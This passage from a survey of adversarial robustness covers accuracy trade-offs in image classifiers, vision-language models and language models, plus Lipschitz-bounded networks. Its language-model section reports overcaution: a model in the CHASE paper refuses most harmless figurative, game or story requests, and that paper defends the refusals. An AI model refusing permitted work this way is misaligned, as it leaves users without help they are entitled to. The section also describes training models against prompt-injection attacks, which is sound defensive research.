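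As β rises, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy, from about four points between β = 0.1 and 1 to about one point between 1 and 5. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by 0.25 points and raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7%, probably because digits are easier to classify.

Zhang and colleagues also constructed an example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Points lie on a line, and their class alternates every ε. A classifier that follows the classes exactly makes no errors on unperturbed points, but an attacker can make every answer wrong. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attack can increase its error. However, the attacks in this example change the true labels, because the budget is large enough to move each point to where the other label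 is correct.

On a wider network with β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network had 47.0% robust accuracy under the same attack, so TRADES seemed to be a large advance.

### Robust overfitting

Much of that lead came from when training stopped. Ordinary networks can usually train until they fit their training images perfectly, with little harm to test accuracy. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, the loss on attacked test images begins to rise after a certain point, often soon after a scheduled cut in the size of the weight updates. This robust overfitting occurred on four image datasets and under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it also affects training with strong multi-step attacks.

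Rice and colleagues found that plain adversarial training with early stopping matched virtually all recent improvements to the method. No other single remedy they tested did significantly better than early stopping.

A later comparison supports this. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, compared networks at the point in training when each was most robust. On a WideResNet-28-10, TRADES had 51.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.0% for plain adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was 2.1 points lower. TRADES remains a convenient way to choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy, but its advantage at a given clean accuracy is small.

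### Why synthetic images help

The cause of robust overfitting is still in dispute. According to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), a common view is that the training sets are too small for robust learning. Adding many images, real or generated, improves both clean and robust accuracy.

The generated images usually come from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in stages. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can produce millions of new ones. Its only source of information is the original images, but it produces many plausible variants of them, which makes it harder for the classifier to memorise individual pictures.

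*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) reports 60.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with generated images as the only extra data, compared with 59.5% for an earlier method. Clean accuracy also rose. Images from diffusion models helped much more than those from generative adversarial networks. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, argue that generated images should also be easy to tell apart, and they guide the diffusion model to produce such images.

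### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far more data and larger models could take this approach. They used TRADES to train networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They varied the quality of the images and measured it by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Their fitted formula for the loss on the attacked test set is

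L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89(1 + FID)^−0.28/D^0.23 + 0.48(1 + FID)^0.16,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. Robust accuracy is then roughly 1.26 − 0.75L.

The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third depends only on image quality. For the largest network in this experiment, with 100 million images from the best generator (FID 1.65), the terms are 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, which gives a robust accuracy of about 71%. Doubling both the model and the dataset would quadruple the compute required and add about two percentage points. Even unlimited scale would give only about 84% with this generator, or about 90% with perfect images.

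They used their scaling laws to choose efficient combinations of model and dataset size. The best network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images. Its clean accuracy was 93.68%, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, up from the previous record of 71.07%. A network with only 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about a point higher than a model over three times its size had achieved with the same amount of computing.

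They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is several hundred million times the computing their record network needed, and it would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

The predicted plateau is a limit for this training method and type of network, not for robustness in general. It also depends on an extrapolation, since no generator had an FID below 1.65. A second formula that fitted the data about as well has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the limit near 87%.

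Robustness on the leaderboard has improved little since then. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's ranking is only 1.6 points more robust than the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues. The best model uses MeanSparse, a technique that filters the features of an already trained network. The ranking covers 98 models from 2018 to 2024, so it would miss any later advance.

Scale also improves robustness slowly outside adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on attacks with no norm budget, such as overlaid masks and style changes. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of only about 3 percentage points in the attacks' success rate.

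### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A plateau below 100% could mean that some attacked images no longer have a correct answer. To check this, three members of Bartoldson's team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record network. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose its original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the whole test set.

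If people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels, and note that this is close to the predicted plateau. The count of 727 is probably the better estimate, because people also misclassified some of the same images before the attack. The close match with the plateau is also not strong evidence, because there were only three raters, all from one team.

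Even so, the result shows that, contrary to the benchmark's assumption, perturbations within the 8/255 budget do not always preserve the true label. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% and people's average accuracy would be 96.5%. The attacks targeted the network rather than the raters, so the human figure is not robust accuracy in the usual sense.

The problem may also affect training. In one example, a ten-step training attack altered an image of a horse so that it could be either a horse or a dog, but its label in adversarial training would still be "horse".

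### Robust features and human perception

About 39% of the invalid images led most of the human raters to the same wrong answer as the network. The attack had added recognisable attributes of birds, deer or dogs to pictures of other things. This is possible because adversarial training changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. That gradient resembles noise in an ordinary network, but Tsipras and colleagues observed that it tends to follow the edges and parts of objects in a robust one. An attacker therefore often has to draw part of another object to fool a robust network.

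Robust networks also rely less on fine texture, which fits Li and Li's model of weak, widespread features.

These changes bring networks somewhat closer to biological vision. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, review studies in which images optimised on robust networks also changed people's judgements and the activity in monkeys' visual cortex. In an earlier experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10, when a robust and an ordinary network classified an image differently, people mostly agreed with the robust one.

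Reznik and colleagues then tested whether robust networks divide images into categories as people do. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with robust accuracies from 42% to 62% at 4/255, and made 1,008 images to which two of them confidently gave different labels. An evolutionary search adjusted the inputs to an image generator until one network classified the image as, for example, a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

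Each network's choices matched people's on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images designed to make it disagree with another network. Guessing would give 50%. A person's choice matched the majority vote of the other people who saw the same image 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The design partly explains these low scores. Each choice matches exactly one of the two networks, so their agreement must average 50%. One network could still have matched people consistently while the others did not, but none did.

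Seventeen other robust networks give a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the images. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people significantly more often.

This result is consistent with the recognisable gradients, because adversarial training constrains a network only within a small distance of its training images, and the generated images can lie far outside that range. The study shows that robust networks still differ from people. It included no ordinarily trained networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training reduced the difference.

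### Attempts to improve the trade-off

Most research on the trade-off changes which perturbations the network trains on. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues studied training images that the network classifies correctly but can misclassify after a change of 0.8/255, a tenth of the perturbation budget. Weakening or removing the perturbations for these images alone barely changed robust accuracy, and a suitably small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations for the other images greatly reduced robustness.

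They concluded that full-strength attacks on images near the decision boundary make the boundary more complicated without helping the network learn anything useful. The attacks may also change the true labels of some of these images, though the experiment did not test this.

Their method gives such images a smaller, fixed perturbation. It also attacks two altered copies of each image, such as differently cropped versions, and blends the attacked copies. The network's output on this blend must match the same blend of its outputs on the two clean copies, which encourages the output to change gradually as the image changes.

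On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, the new method reached 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best-balanced earlier method tested reached 82.27% and 50.75%. On CIFAR-100, the new method reached 56.92% and 28.08%, compared with 56.43% and 27.63%. These gains are small and recover little of the clean accuracy lost to robust training.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) presents a single network that can be adjusted for different attack strengths. The user enters the expected strength, and a small added module rescales and shifts each layer's activations accordingly. The module increases the number of weights by 4.6%. During training, the attack strength varies at random between 0 and 8/255, with extra emphasis on clean images. At higher strength settings, the module scales the activations down slightly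 in every layer, which may suppress unstable responses.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18. Robust accuracy is for twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training at 1/255 | 93.1% | 20.5% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training at random budgets | 87.6% | 39.2% |
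| Adjustable network, set to 0 | 93.9% | 11.7% |
| Adjustable network, set to 8/255 | 87.4% | 45.2% |

Hou and Liu's headline figures for the adjustable network, 93.9% clean and 45.2% robust accuracy, come from different settings. Achieving both would require knowing in advance whether an attacker had altered each image. With the setting fixed at 8/255, the network still beats their ordinary adversarial training by 3.4 points of clean accuracy and 2.1 points of robust accuracy.

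But that baseline seems weak. Wang and colleagues trained the same type of network with plain adversarial training and measured 82.9% clean accuracy and 50.3% robust accuracy against 100-step PGD. Robust overfitting may explain much of the difference, since Wang and colleagues kept the most robust version of each network. In 2019, TRADES with β = 1 had already given 87.0% clean and 44.7% robust accuracy on a ResNet-18, almost the same as the adjustable network set to 8/255.

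The adjustable network also did poorly on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With the WideResNet-28-10 architecture, its robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 was 21.8%, compared with 39.6% for a network trained only at that budget.

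## How much ordinary accuracy adversarially trained models lose

Papers on robust networks usually compare their clean and robust accuracy with those of earlier robust networks. They rarely give the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network, so a reader can't tell whether a clean accuracy of 84% means a loss of 2 points or 10. Bunzel calculated this loss for the 186 models in VanillaBench. On average, the robust models are 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points less accurate on clean data than the best ordinary model, depending on the dataset and perturbation budget. The average gap is 3.5 to 17.5 points when they are compared with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture.

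### Choosing an ordinary model to compare with

Bunzel took most of the reference accuracies from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. They include the best and median ordinary accuracy on each dataset, and the best accuracy published up to the robust model's year. For 184 of the robust models, Bunzel also looked up an ordinary network with the same architecture or, failing that, a related one.

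Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing the robust one. But part of that gap may come from the ordinary model's better architecture, or from its pre-training on hundreds of millions of outside images. A comparison with an ordinary model of the same architecture comes closer to measuring the effect of adversarial training. For example, one robust WideResNet-70-16 has a clean accuracy of 93.25% on CIFAR-10, which is 6.3 points below the best ordinary model but only 2.1 points below an ordinary model with that architecture.

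The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. The "related architecture" column includes the exact matches.

| Ranking | Robust models | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only | Ten most robust models, against the best ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
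| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The choice of reference result matters most on ImageNet, where ordinary results range from 38.1% to 91.0% and the median is 8.4 points below the best. Matching results by year changes almost nothing, because the best ordinary results on CIFAR date from 2020 or earlier and the best on ImageNet dates from 2022.

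The loss in accuracy has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.6%, 25 points below the best ordinary model of that year. By 2024 the average was 77.4% and the gap had narrowed to just under 14 points. On CIFAR-10, the gap shrank from 12.4 to 8.1 points over the same period.

### Problems with the comparison

About half of the adversarially trained models are compared with an ordinarily trained model of a similar architecture, rather than the same one. Nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinarily trained WideResNet-70-16, for instance, so Bunzel used the 95.34% of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. These substitutions make little difference on CIFAR-10, where the exact matches alone give a similar average.

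The CIFAR-100 figure seems to contain a mistake. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below the ordinary model it is compared with. That implies the ordinary model has 95.34% accuracy, which is what the substitute, a WideResNet-28-10, reaches on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it reaches only 80.75%. Nine of the 38 CIFAR-100 models on RobustBench use a WideResNet-70-16, alone or in combination with another network. If all nine were compared with the wrong figure, using 80.75% instead reduces the average gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points, the same as for the exact matches. The most robust model would then be 5.6 points behind instead of 20.2.

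Differences in training recipe also shift the result by a percentage point or more. Bunzel reports 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, while RobustBench lists 94.78%. For ImageNet, Bunzel used reference networks trained with their original recipes instead of newer, improved versions, which probably makes the accuracy loss look smaller than it is.

Extra training data can hide much more of the accuracy loss. The ten models at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list all trained on tens or hundreds of millions of generated images, or build on a network that did. RobustBench does not count these images as extra data. Two models trained with the same loss function, decoupled Kullback–Leibler divergence, suggest how much the images help. A WideResNet-34-10 trained without generated images has a clean accuracy of 85.31%, and a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million of them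 has 92.16%. These are 9.5 and 2.6 points below RobustBench's ordinary network. But the ordinary network trained only on the original images, so if generated images would improve it too, the gap at equal data is more than 2.6 points.

Bunzel tried to remove the advantage that ordinary models get from extra training data by excluding those that used it. The exclusion relies on a label in Papers with Code that appears unreliable, because the best accuracy on every dataset stays the same afterward. On ImageNet, the best model is still CoCa, at 91.0%, even though it was pre-trained on huge collections of captioned images.

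The averages also include some models that are hardly robust. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models have less than 2% robust accuracy, and one of them, a ResNet-18, has the smallest gap of any exact match, at 2.2 points. At the other extreme, a certified model has 44.73% clean accuracy, and leaving it out lowers the average gap to the best ordinary model from 12.0 to 11.6 points.

Several of the ten most robust models are mixtures of a robust and an ordinary network, which raises the group's average clean accuracy. Excluding the mixtures widens the gap to the best ordinary model from 21.2 to 24.6 points in the CIFAR-100 group, which has three, and from 5.9 to 6.2 points in the CIFAR-10 group, which has two.

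As of April 2026, RobustBench's lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at ℓ∞ 8/255 had no entries from 2025 or 2026, so these figures describe models from 2024 and earlier. The MeanSparse network, which came first on CIFAR-10 when Bunzel ranked models by AutoAttack alone, no longer leads. A stronger evaluation lowered its robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network it is based on, by Bartoldson and colleagues.

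A reasonable estimate is that a typical robust model loses about 8 points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. This roughly agrees with experiments in which the same researchers trained one architecture with and without adversarial training, such as Hou and Liu's ResNet-18, which lost 11 points. The best recent models lose less, partly because they are trained on far more data.

### Unequal losses across classes

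An average loss of 8 points can include a much larger loss for some classes of image. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared ordinary and adversarial training class by class, using a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. The table shows the two classes with the highest ordinary error and the two with the lowest.

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Robust accuracy gained (points) |
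|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 17.3 |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 33.5 |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 65.7 |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 59.2 |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on cats by more than it raises robust accuracy, while on cars it raises robust accuracy by 65.7 points and lowers clean accuracy by only 4.3. Every class has the same number of training images, so a shortage of cat images doesn't explain the difference. Xu and colleagues found similar differences with a larger network, with photographs of house numbers, and with ℓ2 budgets.

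Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, point out that ordinary networks are also more accurate on some classes than others, and that adversarial training tends to widen these differences. The table fits this description, with error growing by a factor of 3.4 for cars and 3.1 for cats. Much of the inequality could therefore come from a general rise in error that is largest, in absolute terms, for the hard classes.

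Xu and colleagues used a simple model to show that adversarial training can also favour the easy class directly. For example, two classes might be spread around +3 and −3 on a line, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The first is harder to classify because it is more spread out. A classifier assigns everything above a threshold to the first class. The threshold with the lowest clean error is −0.78, which misclassifies 3.0% of the hard class and 1.3% of the easy one.

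If an attacker can now move any point by 1, the worst attack moves each class towards the other, so the best threshold is the one for classes centred at +2 and −2, which is −0.34. On unaltered points, this threshold misclassifies 4.7% of the hard class and 0.4% of the easy one. The average error rises only from 2.1% to 2.6%, but the hard class's error rises while the easy class's falls. An attack of size 1 equals one standard deviation of the compact class but only half of one for the spread-out class, so protecting the compact class prevents more errors.

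Their remedy, Fair Robust Learning, limits how far any class's error may exceed the average. It treats clean errors and boundary errors separately, following the decomposition behind TRADES, and gives classes that exceed the limit more weight in training. *GF-Score* (2026) lists later methods with the same aim, including some that adjust the strength of the training attack for each class.

### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

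If ordinary networks are more accurate on clean images and robust ones on attacked images, a system could use both. It cannot simply choose between them by checking whether an image has been attacked, because that check could itself be fooled. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, instead let the robust classifier's confidence decide. The mixed probability of class i is

(1 − α)·gᵢ(x) + α·hᵢ(x),

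where g and h are the probabilities from the ordinary and the robust classifier, and α is at least ½. They set g to 1 for the ordinary classifier's chosen class and to 0 for all others. When the two classifiers disagree, the robust one is certain to prevail if its top probability exceeds its second by more than

(1 − α)/α.

With α = 0.8, this threshold is 0.25. Below it, the ordinary classifier can overrule the robust one.

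The method works because robust classifiers usually have larger confidence margins on their correct answers under attack than on their mistakes on clean images. The ordinary classifier can therefore correct many of those mistakes without overriding the robust classifier's correct answers on attacked images, where the ordinary classifier is almost always wrong.

MixedNUTS widens this difference without training either network further. It transforms the robust classifier's scores before mixing, by standardising them, pushing low scores towards zero and raising the rest to a power (about 4 on CIFAR-10). An automatic search over 1,000 images sets α and the three numbers that control the transformation. The search minimises the share of the robust classifier's mistakes on clean images that exceed the threshold, while keeping at least 98.5% of its correct answers on attacked images above the threshold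 (99% on ImageNet).

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier: clean accuracy | Robust classifier: clean / robust accuracy | Mixed classifier: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

Mixing recovered about half of the clean accuracy gap on CIFAR-100 and a little over a third on the other two datasets, but it lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points. Users can later change the balance between clean and robust accuracy by repeating the search with a different target, whereas TRADES requires training a new network for each setting.

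Because the system runs two networks, it needs 25% more computation per image on CIFAR-10, 39% more on CIFAR-100, and twice as much on ImageNet. Some of the gain comes from the ordinary networks' extra training data. In Bunzel's architectural comparison, an earlier mixture of this kind loses about 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 relative to its ordinary network, which reaches 98.50% alone. The comparison gives a loss of only 0.11 points because it uses the substitute network's 95.34% as the reference.

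Mixtures also need careful testing, because standard attacks can fail on them even when they aren't robust. Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to their system, and RobustBench reports the lower figures from that evaluation. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov et al., 2025) reports that a different kind of ensemble, which included a random element, had 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 18.2% under a test designed for that ensemble.

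### Vision-language models

Systems that answer questions about pictures often rely on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. In LLaVA, one such system, CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into features that a language model takes as input. Making the encoder robust can change these features, so the system may answer questions less accurately, even about unaltered pictures.

*Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced FARE to limit this damage. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to classify attacked ImageNet pictures correctly. FARE uses no labels and aims to make the encoder robust while keeping its features as close as possible to the original CLIP's, so users can swap the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the language model.

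The swap still reduces ordinary accuracy. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) found that LLaVA captioned clean pictures and answered questions about them best with the original CLIP, which gave no protection against attack. Among the robust encoders, FARE came closest to the original CLIP's performance. The paper's newer method beat FARE by only 0.9 percentage points in question-answering accuracy at a budget of 4/255.

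Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that keeping an encoder close to CLIP also limits how robust it can become. They dropped this requirement and trained LLaVA to work with encoders that had been adversarially trained on a huge set of captioned web images. Under strong attacks, question-answering accuracy was 11.7 points higher on average than with encoders kept close to CLIP and swapped in. When they instead applied adversarial training directly to a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, it did worse on both clean and attacked images, so losing accuracy in robust training does not always make a model more robust.

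Even fairly small perturbations remain difficult to defend against. A CLIP model fine-tuned with the method from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) averaged 56.1% clean accuracy over 14 datasets, and 33.6% under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 1/255.

### Language models

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains that adversarial training of language models, unlike that of image classifiers, usually aims to stop the model from producing harmful text whatever the prompt. The training can therefore make the model perform worse on ordinary tasks or refuse harmless requests.

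To limit both, Hu and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss,

λ·E[D_KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p(·|x))],

where p₀ and p are the word probabilities of the original and the new model, and the average covers a set of ordinary conversations. The divergence D_KL is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, so the penalty discourages any change in how the model handles normal requests.

Adversarial training can nevertheless reduce ordinary accuracy considerably. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports results for two small models trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The researchers trained the models on two sets of attacks, RL-Hammer and PISmith, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate given answers, and reinforcement learning rewards good answers that the model produces itself. They then tested the models on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo,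 a benchmark for assistants that use tools. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of tasks completed.

| Model and training attacks | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 60 | 53 | 48 |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 60 | 59 | 52 |
| Llama-8B, RL-Hammer | 39 | 29 | 15 |
| Llama-8B, PISmith | 39 | 25 | 16 |

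With so few tasks, the difference between 60 and 59 is too small to be meaningful, but Llama-8B lost more than half of its successes after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning did less harm in all four comparisons. The loss evidently depends heavily on the model and the method, and larger models may behave differently.

Refusals can be just as uneven. The adversarially trained model in *CHASE* (2026) answered more than 60% of harmless factual questions that sounded dangerous, but only 6 of 25 harmless prompts that used figurative language. It also refused most harmless requests framed as games or stories. The paper defends these refusals on the grounds that attackers often use the same framings. That may suit some applications, but such a model would be almost useless to a novelist.

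Better training methods can reduce the loss of accuracy. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to the training attacks that the model handles worst. In its best case, this lowered the success rate of attacks from 3.1% to 1.3% and raised average performance on knowledge questions and harmless requests from 80.7% to 83.2%. The baseline was another adversarially trained model, so these results show a better trade-off but don't show that adversarial training left ordinary accuracy intact. Some of the other models refused more harmless requests as they became more robust.

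Language models that refuse more are not generally safer. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examined 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The sample is small and the models differ in many ways besides robust training, so this comparison could easily miss a moderate trade-off within any one model.

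## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Adversarial training makes networks more robust but offers no guarantee. Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant provides one by limiting how much its scores can change for a given change in the image. For each image, this gives a distance within which no attack can alter the network's answer. These networks usually lose at least as much clean accuracy as adversarially trained ones, although their guarantees cover much smaller changes.

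### From margin to certificate

Let F(x) be the list of class scores that a network computes from an image x. Under the ℓ2 norm, its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of images x and x′. If L = 1, moving the image a distance of 0.1 moves the list of scores by at most 0.1.

To alter the answer, an attacker has to close the margin between the highest score and a rival. The most efficient way is to lower the first and raise the second by the same amount t. The list of scores then moves by √(t² + t²) = √2·t, and the margin shrinks by 2t, which is √2 times as much. A change δ moves the list by at most L‖δ‖, so it closes at most √2·L‖δ‖ of the margin. No change shorter than

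margin / (√2·L)

can therefore alter the answer.

Suppose the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.3. With L = 1, the certified radius is 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.424, just over 108/255. If we know only that L is at most 1,000, the radius is 0.000424. That is about a tenth of one brightness step in a single colour value, so the certificate is useless.

The divisor √2 applies when the Lipschitz constant applies to the whole list of scores together. If each score separately has a constant of 1, two scores can each move by the full ‖δ‖, so the divisor is 2 and the radius in the example drops to 0.3.

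A large margin does not protect a network unless its Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues measured the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 as they moved from a CIFAR-10 image towards the decision boundary, and it fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Once the constant is known, computing a certificate takes a single run of the network. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents certificates for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Its method was about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image.

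### Why multiplying layer bounds gives a loose result

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*. An upper bound is easy to get by multiplying the constants of the layers. If one layer magnifies changes by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they magnify them by at most 6. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1, so it doesn't change the bound.

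This bound is usually far too high, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but the pair leaves every input unchanged, so its true constant is 1. For ten such pairs in a row, the bound is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

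Semidefinite programming gives tighter bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant L, but the computation grows with the cube of the number of hidden units. Even knowing L exactly would not make an ordinary network robust, since small changes to the input really do alter its answers. Dividing all the scores by L doesn't help, because it shrinks the margin by the same factor. Designers therefore build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which keeps the bound at 1 however deep the network is, and train the network to have large margins.

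### Keeping each layer at 1

Spectral normalisation, the simplest method, divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value. The other singular values may end up well below 1, and *LipSSD* (2026) points out that this weakens the gradients during training. It also makes the network less steep in some directions than the constraint allows. If ten layers each halve the same direction, differences between images along it shrink about a thousandfold and hardly affect the margin.

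Orthogonal matrices avoid this because all their singular values are exactly 1. They satisfy WᵀW = I, and multiplying by one rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. An ordinary training step would destroy this property. Designers preserve it in several ways:

- Björck's method repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each round turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.
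- The Cayley transform starts from a matrix θ that training can change freely. It computes A = θ − θᵀ and then W = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), which is orthogonal for every θ. In two dimensions, if A has the entries a and −a off its diagonal, W is a rotation by twice the angle whose tangent is a. With a = 1 it is a quarter turn.
- Manifold optimisation starts with an orthogonal W and moves only along the set of orthogonal matrices. It removes the part of the gradient that points off this set, and multiplies W by the matrix exponential of the step that remains. This exponential is itself orthogonal, so the new W is too.

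Convolutional layers are harder to constrain because a small filter applied across a whole image acts as one very large matrix. A Fourier transform splits this matrix into small matrices, one for each spatial frequency, and the Cayley transform can then make each small matrix orthogonal. The network has to convert its activations to frequencies and back in every such layer.

The proof depends on computing the constant correctly. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, the usual way to estimate a largest singular value, approaches it from below. If the method stops early, the estimate is too low and the certified radius too large. They also describe how a formal check of one published certifier found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the certifier approved 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

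### Why ReLU wastes the allowed slope

With two classes, the best possible certificate equals the true distance to the decision boundary. A single score can provide this certificate if its gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere, so every layer has to preserve the gradient's norm. ReLU preserves the gradient only at units with positive input and sets it to zero at the others.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, proved that the conflict is unavoidable in a plain stack of layers. Their result covers networks whose weight matrices have no singular value above 1, and whose activation function applies to each unit separately and never decreases, as with ReLU. If such a network has a slope of 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear, so its decision boundary can bend only if the slope is below 1 in some regions.

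For example, a ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using the weights (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second. Each weight vector has length √2, so the product of the layer bounds is 2, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is only 1. Shrinking the weights to bring the product down to 1 leaves |x|/2, which halves every margin and every certified radius.

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each. In MaxMin, the groups are pairs sorted from largest to smallest, so (3, 5) becomes (5, 3) and (5, 3) stays the same. Sorting preserves the gradient's length because it only rearranges numbers, and it is non-linear because the rearrangement depends on the input. Taking absolute values also preserves the gradient's length and is equally expressive. For example, it can be combined with rotations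 to sort (3, 5). Rotating the pair by 45° gives (−2, 8)/√2, and making the first entry positive and rotating back gives (5, 3).

GroupSort networks can provably approximate any function with a single output and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The proof uses a different constraint on the weights from the one that works best in practice, which is to make the weight matrices orthogonal. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) note that orthogonal networks still lack such a proof, but say they had not come across a function that these networks failed to approximate.

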